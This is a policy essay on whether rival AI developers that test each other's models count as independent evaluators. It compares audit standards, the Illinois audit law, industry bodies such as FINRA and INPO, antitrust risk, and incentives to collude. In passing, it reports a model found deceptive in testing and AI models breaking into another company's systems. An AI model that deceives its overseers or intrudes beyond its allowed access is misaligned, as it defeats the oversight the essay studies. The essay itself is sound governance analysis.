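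The threat of liability may deter companies from taking part. A company that expects a warning to end up in court has a good reason not to invite one. This is one guess about why Anthropic and OpenAI never completed their 2026 agreement. Both companies have also sought control over what outside evaluators publish, and they would be unlikely to give a competitor more freedom than a non-profit. The tested company might also sue if a warning turned out to be wrong, so the tester's lawyers would probably tone down the wording.

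A developer could also cite clean reports from seven rivals in its defence after its model caused an accident, even if each rival had spent only two days testing it. A contract could deal with some of this by requiring every tester to state what it did and did not test, and requiring the developer to answer each warning in writing before release. The companies would have to sign the contract before anyone knew whose model would do worst.

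### Starting at once

Musk said in July that his system should begin "immediately" and that even six months was a long time in AI. In September he said that nobody needed to convene the United Nations first. He accepted that Congress might create a regulator later. His precedent was the American film industry, which set up its own ratings under pressure from government censors. That precedent better fits a different proposal, because films are rated by a board run by the studios' trade association rather than by rival studios.

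The 2025 swap shows that two companies can start without a new law or institution, but the models they tested were already on sale. By the summer of 2026, governments were ahead of rivals in gaining access to unreleased models. President Trump signed an order in June asking companies to voluntarily let the government examine unreleased models, and OpenAI previewed the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol to officials before its launch. Rivals had no comparable arrangement, and xAI did not even belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

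The Chinese part of the plan looks likely to take even longer. Musk thought this part would probably require an agreement with China, and Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reported that experts thought a sweeping AI deal was unlikely at the following week's meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Companies could exchange tests without such a deal, but they seem unlikely to hand over unreleased models against their governments' wishes.

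The workload could also be heavy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released new models in the month before Musk's July interview. Under his rules, each would have had at least three rival models to test that month, with a week or two for each, while preparing its own launch. It would be easier to start smaller. For instance, xAI could give its competitors early access to its next model and invite them to do the same.

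### Trade secrets and distillation

A company that gives a rival early access to a new model reveals what the model can do while the rival still has time to change its own launch date, prices or advertising. The rival may also use the model's answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation.

When the interviewer put a version of this objection to Musk in September, he replied that the test tools would log everything, so an attempt to distil a model or steal intellectual property should be easy to see. That is probably true of a crude attempt, since copying a model's general abilities takes many answers on many subjects. Limiting the number of queries would also help. But a log can't show what the tester does with the answers afterwards, and a thorough safety test of coding agents may produce the sort of long, skilled transcripts that a competitor would like to train on.

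Companies can promise not to retain the data, as Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to do in their 2026 talks. Such a promise is more reliable if the testers work apart from the people who train models and someone can inspect the tester's systems. But staff will still remember what they learned, and an engineer who has spent two weeks with a rival's unreleased model will know if it is much better at mathematics.

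Suleyman told Semafor that building models by distillation often leads to a dead end, because "you’ve basically stuffed your model full of somebody else’s knowledge", and that Microsoft was building its own models with "zero distillation". If he is right, a developer has less to lose from giving rivals early access than it fears. It might still refuse, since even a poor imitation can take customers from the original if it is cheap enough.

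A developer that reads its logs to catch distillation also sees the rival's questions, and can train its next model to handle them well. The rival may then hold back its best tests, or have to write new ones for every round. The companies could avoid some of this by running the tests on a neutral party's computers, so that the developer never sees the questions and the tester gets only the scores and a few transcripts. But the tester could then no longer read everything and follow up on whatever looked odd, which is how OpenAI noticed that Opus 4 was deceptive without using the vocabulary of lying.

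## The case against treating a reciprocal evaluator as independent

A rival's report can be accurate and useful without being independent. Courts learn a lot from the expert witnesses each side hires, but judges don't treat them as neutral. Critics of reciprocal evaluation can therefore accept that rivals are skilled, well equipped and keen to find faults, but they object to calling the result independent. Most people who rely on an independent evaluation can't repeat the tests, so they trust the report partly because they believe its writer had nothing to gain or lose by it.

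Developers also have a growing incentive to call their evaluators independent. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. If reciprocal evaluation counted as independent, two developers could keep that pledge by testing each other's systems and never giving anyone else access.

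### Professional rules on swaps

Internal auditors work inside an organisation and check its controls. Their profession's standards require outsiders to assess the auditors' work at least once every five years. Two audit departments could save money by assessing each other, but the profession advises against treating this as independent. IIA-Australia's *Selecting an External Quality Assessment EQA Assessor* (2025), a factsheet from the Australian branch of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), rules out "reciprocal peer assessments between two organisations". Under the same factsheet, assessments rotated among three or more peers "may be considered independent", even if all the peers belong to the same industry.

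The IIA's *Quality Assessment Manual, Chapter 5*, written under an older version of the standards, treats experience in organisations of similar size, industry and technical complexity as especially valuable in an assessor. This is close to Musk's argument for using rivals. The profession values a peer's knowledge but still rejects reciprocal assessments, so skill evidently doesn't make up for reciprocity.

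The rule about swaps is fairly soft, however. According to IIA's *Quality services frequently asked questions*, the current standard on external assessments leaves most of the meaning of "independent" to guidance. One suggestion is that assessors attest that they have no conflicts of interest "in fact or appearance". Readers of the guidance also differ slightly on rotation among three or more organisations. Wolters Kluwer (2025), which sells audit software, tells customers that it "will likely" meet the criteria, while the Australian factsheet says only that it "may".

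American accounting firms also review each other's work, in a programme run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Firms find their own reviewers, and AICPA (2026) gives advice on selecting one. The programme's standards bar a firm from reviewing the firm that carried out its own most recent review, so two firms can't just take turns. If B has just reviewed A, A can't review B until some other firm has reviewed A. The bar then lapses. That matters little among thousands of accounting firms, but it would matter a good deal among five or six AI developers, because the same developers would soon be paired again.

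The 2025 evaluation swap between Anthropic and OpenAI would fail the Institute of Internal Auditors' test for independence. Musk's plan would probably fail it too, because the institute's exception is for assessments that rotate, and his eight or nine members would all be testing the same members that test them.

The two professions' rules do not bind AI developers and were not written for quite this problem. Two internal audit departments usually gain nothing from embarrassing each other, so the main danger when they swap reviews is leniency. AI developers also have a commercial reason to be harsh. This second conflict of interest does not make them more independent, so it does not justify looser rules for AI.

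### How a rival measures up to *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, proposes requirements for proper outside auditing of AI developers. Its several dozen authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would compete with rival developers for auditing work, so some of them have an interest in who qualifies as an auditor. Most of the criteria are familiar from other kinds of auditing, though, and they are easy to apply to a rival developer.

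A rival would fail two of these conditions however carefully the companies designed the swap. The first is that auditors must be third parties "free from commercial or political influence". OpenAI can keep its testers away from its sales staff, but it still decides whether to publish their report and still sells a product that competes with Claude. Political influence is also a problem because developers lobby over the same laws, and a finding that a competitor's model is dangerous could help or hurt a bill that the tester's employer cares about.

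Another safeguard is a cooling-off period for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. It gives old loyalties time to fade and makes it harder for auditors to seek jobs with the company they are auditing. A rival's testers still work in the industry and return to building competing models after the test, so any cooling-off period would exclude them.

Reciprocal evaluations also have trouble meeting two more of the paper's criteria, though better rules could help. The paper calls for standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI chose each other and negotiated their own terms, but an outside body could write the terms and choose the pairs. The paper also says that a company should be able to correct factual errors in an audit without gaining undue influence over its conclusions. In a reciprocal evaluation,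 company A may ask company B to soften a sentence while B is waiting to hear what A will say about B's own model, so even a fair correction could look like part of a trade. The companies could avoid this by finishing both reports before either sees the other's.

A rival developer has strong expertise, perhaps more than any non-profit. It could also easily disclose its financial relationships, as the paper requires. Microsoft, for example, would have to declare its stake in OpenAI before testing an OpenAI model. But purely financial disclosure would miss the main conflict in a swap, which is that the developer being evaluated will also report on the evaluator's own system. The paper also calls for payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients, but these would not address that conflict because a swap involves no fee.

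Even a rival that met all these conditions would probably not get enough access to conduct a proper audit. The paper says auditors may need to see a model's internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. It defines four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. The second, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's own claims. A rival testing through an API probably could not reach that level.

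The paper does leave room for rivals to help. An organisation that lacks the expertise for an audit can use subcontractors or form a consortium. A third-party evaluator could use a rival's tests, or even its engineers, and still decide what to test and what to report. The rival would still have a conflict of interest, but an evaluator without a competing model would be responsible for the conclusions.

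### What the law leaves open

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this requirement the law's most significant departure from similar laws in California and New York. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire a third party every year from 2028 to perform "an independent audit" of whether it has followed its published safety framework and met the Act's other requirements. Developers therefore could not satisfy the law just by testing each other's models, but one might still offer to carry out the whole audit for another.

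The Act does not expressly forbid a company from using a rival as its auditor. It doesn't define "third party" or mention competitors. Elsewhere it uses the same phrase for anyone outside the company that the company makes a model available to, which would include a rival. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to people with expertise in the safety of frontier models, and a rival has both.

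Under the Act's clearest test of independence, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". That would presumably bar Microsoft and OpenAI from auditing each other, but it is much less clear that it would bar OpenAI from auditing Anthropic. OpenAI stands to gain if Anthropic loses customers, but in ordinary legal usage a financial interest in a company means something like shares or a loan. A court could read the phrase more broadly, and some AI companies have large contracts with each other that might count.

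The Act also forbids making payment depend on the audit's results. Suppose A and B audit each other in exchange, and no money changes hands. If each understands that a mild report will earn a mild report, a prosecutor might argue that the return audit is a payment whose value depends on the result. This argument would be bold, and very hard to prove if the companies had never put the understanding into words.

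A better argument against rivals rests on the word "independent" and on the requirement that audits follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use nearly the same phrase for their own standards, which require independence in fact and in appearance. If a court took those standards as a guide, a reciprocal auditor would probably not qualify as independent. But no recognised auditing standards exist for the safety of frontier models, as NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, complained in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). It argued that its members could face penalties of up to $3 million under rules that nobody could interpret. A developer could use the same uncertainty to argue that no accepted standard rules out a rival as its auditor.

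The Act gives outsiders a second role that suits rivals better. Each developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, and must publish how far "third-party evaluators" were involved in assessing each new model. This part of the Act does not require those evaluators to be independent. A developer could apparently list a reciprocal evaluation there, which seems a sensible place for it, as long as it didn't mislead readers about the arrangement. The main danger is that readers will assume "third-party" means "independent".

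The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks companies to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the models that pose the greatest risks. One of its exceptions covers a company that has looked for such evaluators and found none. Counting rivals as independent could let a developer appoint one and avoid third parties altogether, while excluding them makes it easier for the developer to claim this exception.

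Some of the industry's own definitions of independence have the same gap as the Illinois law. Anthropic says that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI could meet both conditions when evaluating Anthropic. These conditions address the conflicts of a hired evaluator, who may go easy on a client, but not those of a competitor whose own model the company will evaluate next.

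### Third-party evaluators also depend on developers

Defenders of mutual evaluation can reasonably reply that the supposedly independent evaluators aren't very independent either. In September, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that there were many questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Third-party evaluators rely on developers for money, staff and access, while a rival developer with its own income and engineers depends on them much less.

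Money is the most obvious weakness. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so bad news about AI safety could hurt that business. Anthropic's announcement said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

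METR has kept more distance from AI companies. It says it has not accepted funding from them and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. Most of its money comes from charitable donors, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. But AI companies give it a significant amount of free use of their models, which it needs for evaluations, research and engineering. In an earlier appeal for donations, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, METR was still willing to accept donations from some AI company employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if the donations made up less than half of its funding.

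Barnes also said that soaring pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit. This affects independence as well as skill, because an evaluator who might later want a much better-paid job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

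These criticisms of METR are serious, but they do little to show that a rival developer would be independent. A team from OpenAI would also have social ties to Anthropic, since several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If friendships and shared offices make METR fail the accountants' test, OpenAI fails it more clearly.

A rival does have one advantage over a small non-profit, which is that it is harder to intimidate. Google could lose Anthropic's goodwill and still pay its testers, whereas a small non-profit that lost access to several leading developers' models would have little left to evaluate. In 2025 OpenAI published criticism of Claude four weeks after Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to it. A non-profit in the same position might have been more nervous about publishing.

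Other people can reduce a third party's dependence. Governments or a common fund could pay METR to test models, better pay could help it keep staff, and it could move to another building. None of this would be quick or easy, but METR could still do its job afterwards, probably better. OpenAI, by contrast, will have an interest in how Claude compares with its own models for as long as it sells them, and if it stopped selling them, it would no longer be a rival.

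Access is the hardest problem for third parties, because the developer has what the evaluator needs. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that outside testers were short of time and often had to share one connection to a model, whose usage limits prevented large or thorough evaluations. Access has improved since then, but unevenly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools. OpenAI announced in November that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". Its chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of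 that.

Deep access has not given METR full control of its reports. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed METR to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. This is a useful protection because readers know where they are relying on METR's word, but they still can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

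The same access led to a public disagreement. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered the danger that AI might automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This shows that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still contradict it in public, on a question that no outsider could have studied through an API. But one disagreement doesn't prove that METR is independent, just as OpenAI's frankness in 2025 didn't prove that OpenAI was.

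Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's staff had seen that information but could not publish it. An evaluator from a rival developer would work for one of those other developers, so Anthropic would have had the same reason to withhold the information from it.

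## The case for an industry body that assigns and checks evaluators

Supporters of an industry body argue that developers' engineers should help with the testing because they know better than most outsiders how models fail. But they don't think a developer should choose who tests its models, or decide with the tester what the report will say. Under their proposal, a common body would pick the testers, set the tests and hold the results.

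Suppose an industry body tests B's new model with four engineers on loan from four other companies, and the body's own staff lead the team and sign the report. If B resented a harsh finding, it would not know which engineer was responsible, and it could not choose which companies its own engineers evaluated later. The risk of reprisal, *r* in the earlier comparison, would therefore fall sharply. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, which a later section covers, also suggests that evaluators are more honest when the company under inspection doesn't choose them. However, all the body's members would still share an interest in mild reports. The body might even strengthen that interest, because the members would pay for it and perhaps appoint its leaders.

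### Hassabis's proposal and the FINRA model

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the best-known version of this idea on 14 July 2026. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokerage firms, which must join if they deal with the public. It writes rules, sends examiners into firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

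FINRA employs its own examiners and does not send one broker to inspect another, so an AI body that copied it closely would replace mutual evaluation rather than organise it. Hassabis would use developers' expertise mainly at the start, when they would help write the first tests. The body would later build its own "held-out" tests, which developers could not train their models to pass because they would never have seen them. Third-party auditors would also help.

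Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, which is at least twice as long as Musk would give rivals. Once the tests had proved reliable, new models above a certain level of capability would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would use benchmarks to set that level. Industry would provide most of the funding. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted a majority of the board to be independent and the body to be running before the end of the year.

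Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal "thoughtful", according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, 2026) describes this agency as one that could block model releases from its first day.

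For a while a government-backed version looked likely. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a body under the SEC and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design it. The plan then stalled. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

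### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information reported that in September the three companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The authority's main tasks under the plan would be to support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out what the developers' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. The working group had not agreed whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but 李 reports that some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up and wanted to add further tests. Nobody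 had settled how the two bodies would divide the work, who could join the authority or how members would be admitted. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority's enforcement powers were also unclear.

None of the four tasks involves assigning evaluators. If the authority only certifies auditors, a developer can still pick the certified auditor it likes best, pay it, and replace it next year. Certification would keep out incompetent evaluators, but it would do little about the pressure on competent ones to please the client. To address that pressure, the authority would also have to decide which evaluator tests which developer.

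The candidates for its top posts show how hard it is to staff such a body with outsiders. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI and before that a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, about becoming chief executive. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both are experts in the subject, but Barnes would advise a body that decides whether METR and its competitors qualify as auditors, and Christiano would advise one that sets standards for OpenAI. Some candidates had not been contacted, and several may no longer be under consideration.

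The plan seems to have changed little in public since then. On 12 October, Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, still described the companies as building the authority, and no launch had been announced by early December. The White House Accord of 29 September added a second forum. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Huang, had opposed the earlier plan for a government-backed body. The accord is voluntary, and the six companies had already adopted several of its recommendations (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

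### How the nuclear industry's body works

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a closer model than FINRA for a body that uses its members' own experts. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The standard account is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees.

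INPO evaluates each plant roughly every two years. Its staff first study the plant's records. A team then spends about two weeks on site, watching operators and maintenance crews and interviewing managers. INPO employees lead the team, but some members are "peers" on loan from other companies' plants. These peers know what good work looks like because they do the same jobs at their own plants, and they take ideas back with them. The team compares what it has seen with INPO's written standards and gives the plant a list of weaknesses. The plant's managers must then explain how they will fix them.

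INPO also grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it discusses them with the company's leaders and reveals them to the other chief executives at a private meeting. Rees found that this put powerful pressure on chief executives. One who might have dismissed a technical report did not want to face his peers when they knew his plant was the worst in the country. The industry's mutual insurer adds financial pressure by taking the grades into account when it sets premiums.

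INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency with its own inspectors and the power to shut a plant down. In Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its senior management was at fault, and the company's top two executives soon left. INPO had diagnosed the problem better than the NRC, but it needed the NRC's order to get the company to act.

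Reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the years after INPO's founding. How much INPO contributed is unclear, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. INPO's visits have missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

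Another drawback of the system is secrecy. INPO shares its reports with the NRC on condition that they stay private. A public-interest group sued to obtain them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with visiting peers, but people who live near a reactor can't find out its grade. An AI body that worked this way might be independent in fact without improving the appearance of independence.

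### What AI developers have in common with nuclear operators

The companies accepted all this mainly because, after Three Mile Island, each believed that one more bad accident anywhere could end nuclear power throughout the country. Rees's title refers to this shared risk. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to help pay the damages if an accident at any reactor costs more than that reactor's insurance covers.

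AI developers are to some extent exposed to each other's failures. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the whole industry came under pressure. But a scandal at one developer can also help another, because customers who lose confidence in ChatGPT can switch to Claude the same day. In 1987, by contrast, a household in Pennsylvania had to buy electricity from the local company even if it had lost confidence in the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

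That lack of competition made it easy for plants to let each other in. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies set up a safety institute like INPO. It warned that this would be harder for them, partly because they competed and would worry about revealing proprietary information to rivals. AI developers have the same worry, and probably more reason for it. Some evidence suggests that competition need not harm safety. From the late 1990s, many American reactors passed to owners that sold power in competitive markets, and the economist Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. However, the NRC and INPO still monitored those owners, and a plant's operating methods are much less valuable to a competitor than an unreleased model.

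Nuclear operators also agreed fairly early on what good practice was. Many of INPO's first leaders came from the US Navy, which had run reactors under strict discipline since the 1950s. AI has no such tradition, and developers still disagree over basic matters such as when a refusal counts as a fault.

Peer pressure could work among AI companies, whose chief executives plainly care what the others think of them. But a chief executive who ranks last among three companies can blame the two competitors, and so can dismiss the result more easily than one who ranks last among several dozen. AI developers also lack a mutual insurer that could charge the worst performer more.

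The biggest difference is the regulator. Austin argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the Standards Authority would have no equivalent. CAISI tests models by agreement, and its director resigned in July after about three months. The government can act, as it did in June when it froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Axios reported that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules to follow. Fear of another order may push developers towards an industry body, but the NRC strengthened INPO by being predictable. Peach Bottom's owner knew what it had to fix to reopen, whereas an AI company could pass every test the Standards Authority set and still have its model frozen.

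The chemical industry's experience suggests that an industry body can be ineffective without a regulator or sanctions behind it. American chemical companies created Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, and for years the programme had no outside checks and no real penalties for members that ignored it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than similar companies outside the programme. The most likely explanation is that poor performers joined to benefit from the programme's reputation. As reported, the plan for the Standards Authority looks more like early Responsible Care than like INPO, though the companies could still add penalties or bring in the government.

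### Leniency towards every member

A body that depends on its members for money may go easy on all of them. Kahn reports that critics have made this charge against FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly said that it favours the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines were too low and that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. The consulting firm SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG is not a neutral judge, since its business is advising lawyers in securities cases.

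FINRA oversees thousands of firms and could lose one without serious harm. But an AI body with three founders would get perhaps a third of its budget from each, so any one of them could cripple it by leaving. Hassabis's independent majority on the board would help only if the companies could not choose or remove those directors. The body would be safer if members also had to commit their money several years in advance, with no refund if they left after a bad report.

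The body could also publish every result with the test conditions, so that outsiders could see whether it had ever failed a member's model. INPO keeps its reports private, but that works because the NRC can read them. If an AI body had no regulator and didn't publish its results, people would have to trust its word.

### Smaller developers and open-weight models

The companies outside the plan complain instead that the body would be too hard on them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

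Hassabis's exemption for less capable models answers part of this, since most start-ups would never face the tests. The difficulty remains for companies near the threshold, because the body would decide which benchmarks define a "frontier" model, and its founders would know which competitor was about to reach them. A month of testing and a compliance department would cost Google almost nothing relative to its income, but could seriously burden a company with one promising model.

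A standard that requires a company to monitor its users or switch off a dangerous feature would also disadvantage developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers can do neither once a model is on other people's machines. The founders' main products would pass easily because they stay on the founders' own computers. There may still be good reason to test open-weight models more strictly before release, since a mistake is permanent. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations but could come under the standards later, in which case they would be bound by rules they had no part in writing.

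Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the board, which would be an easy remedy. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further, arguing that developers' expertise should inform the rules but that government should have final authority over them.

### Antitrust risk

Competitors can also break the law by agreeing on standards. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said his staff discussed information-sharing and collaboration among AI companies "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

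A case from 1982 resembles what Gomez fears. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote safety codes for boilers, with industry volunteers on its committees. One volunteer worked for the leading maker of a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. After a small company called Hydrolevel brought out a competing device, this volunteer helped draft a question to the society, and the committee's chairman sent back a reply implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The leading maker's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it gained nothing from the scheme. A body that lets OpenAI's engineers help decide whether Cohere's model is dangerous would be open to the same abuse and the same kind of lawsuit.

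In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an order stopping the alleged agreement. The complaint does not challenge mutual testing or allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. It relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had confirmed that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google. The plaintiffs present this sequence as an agreement made in public by companies that knew the legal risk.

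The lawsuit still matters to a testing body, because Lehane was describing joint work on safety and the plaintiffs use his words as evidence of a slowdown. Hassabis's own proposal would allow the standards body to coordinate a slowdown if things became serious enough. Having the same organisation test systems and coordinate a slowdown would make the testing much easier to attack.

According to Claims Journal, Lehane said the companies needed no waiver to coordinate on safety. Yet Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the exchange of information about loss of control, cyber and biological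 threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. That might often cover test results, but it would not cover an agreement to delay a release.

Testing alone probably needs no antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies' critics and supporters tend to assume. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a harder case, in which competitors agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption even for that, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a Justice Department letter on whether it would challenge a particular plan. One thought a standards organisation could work under current law, while another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in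 the name of safety.

One contributor also doubted that safety could excuse a restraint on competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the Court rejected that defence. The body would be safest legally if it tested models, published its findings and left each company free to release whatever it liked. But INPO and FINRA get results because a bad report has consequences, and antitrust lawyers will look first at any consequence that three competitors agree to impose on a fourth.

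## Do reciprocal evaluators go easy on each other?

Two companies that test each other can keep quiet about each other's faults without discussing it. The earlier comparison of *g* with *r* × *L* covered a single decision and at most one harsh report in return. If the companies expect to keep testing each other for years, each has more to lose by speaking up, and silence can become stable.

### When silence pays

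As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose A and B test each other in every round, and each always finds a serious fault. If a company publishes the fault, it gains *g*, perhaps because some customers switch, and the other company loses *c* (the harm called *L* earlier). If it stays silent, it gains nothing and does no harm. Let *g* be 2 and *c* be 5.

In any single round, A does better by publishing, whatever B does. But if both publish, each gains 2 and loses 5, which leaves it 3 worse off than if both had stayed silent. Suppose also that once either company publishes, both publish in every later round. A's best choice then depends on *d*, the weight it gives each round relative to the one before. This weight is 1 if A cares about the next round as much as this one, and 0 if it doesn't care about the next round at all or knows there won't be one.

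If A breaks the silence, it gains 2 in this round and every later one. It loses 5 in every later round but nothing in this one, because B has been silent until now. Since the losses start one round after the gains, A has to multiply the losses by *d* before comparing the two. Silence therefore holds if *d* × *c* is at least *g*, that is, if *d* is at least *g*/*c*, which here is 2/5, or 0.4. A company with a lower *d* would count a loss in the next round as less than 40% as bad as the same loss today. Few companies are that impatient if the next round is six months away and sure to happen.

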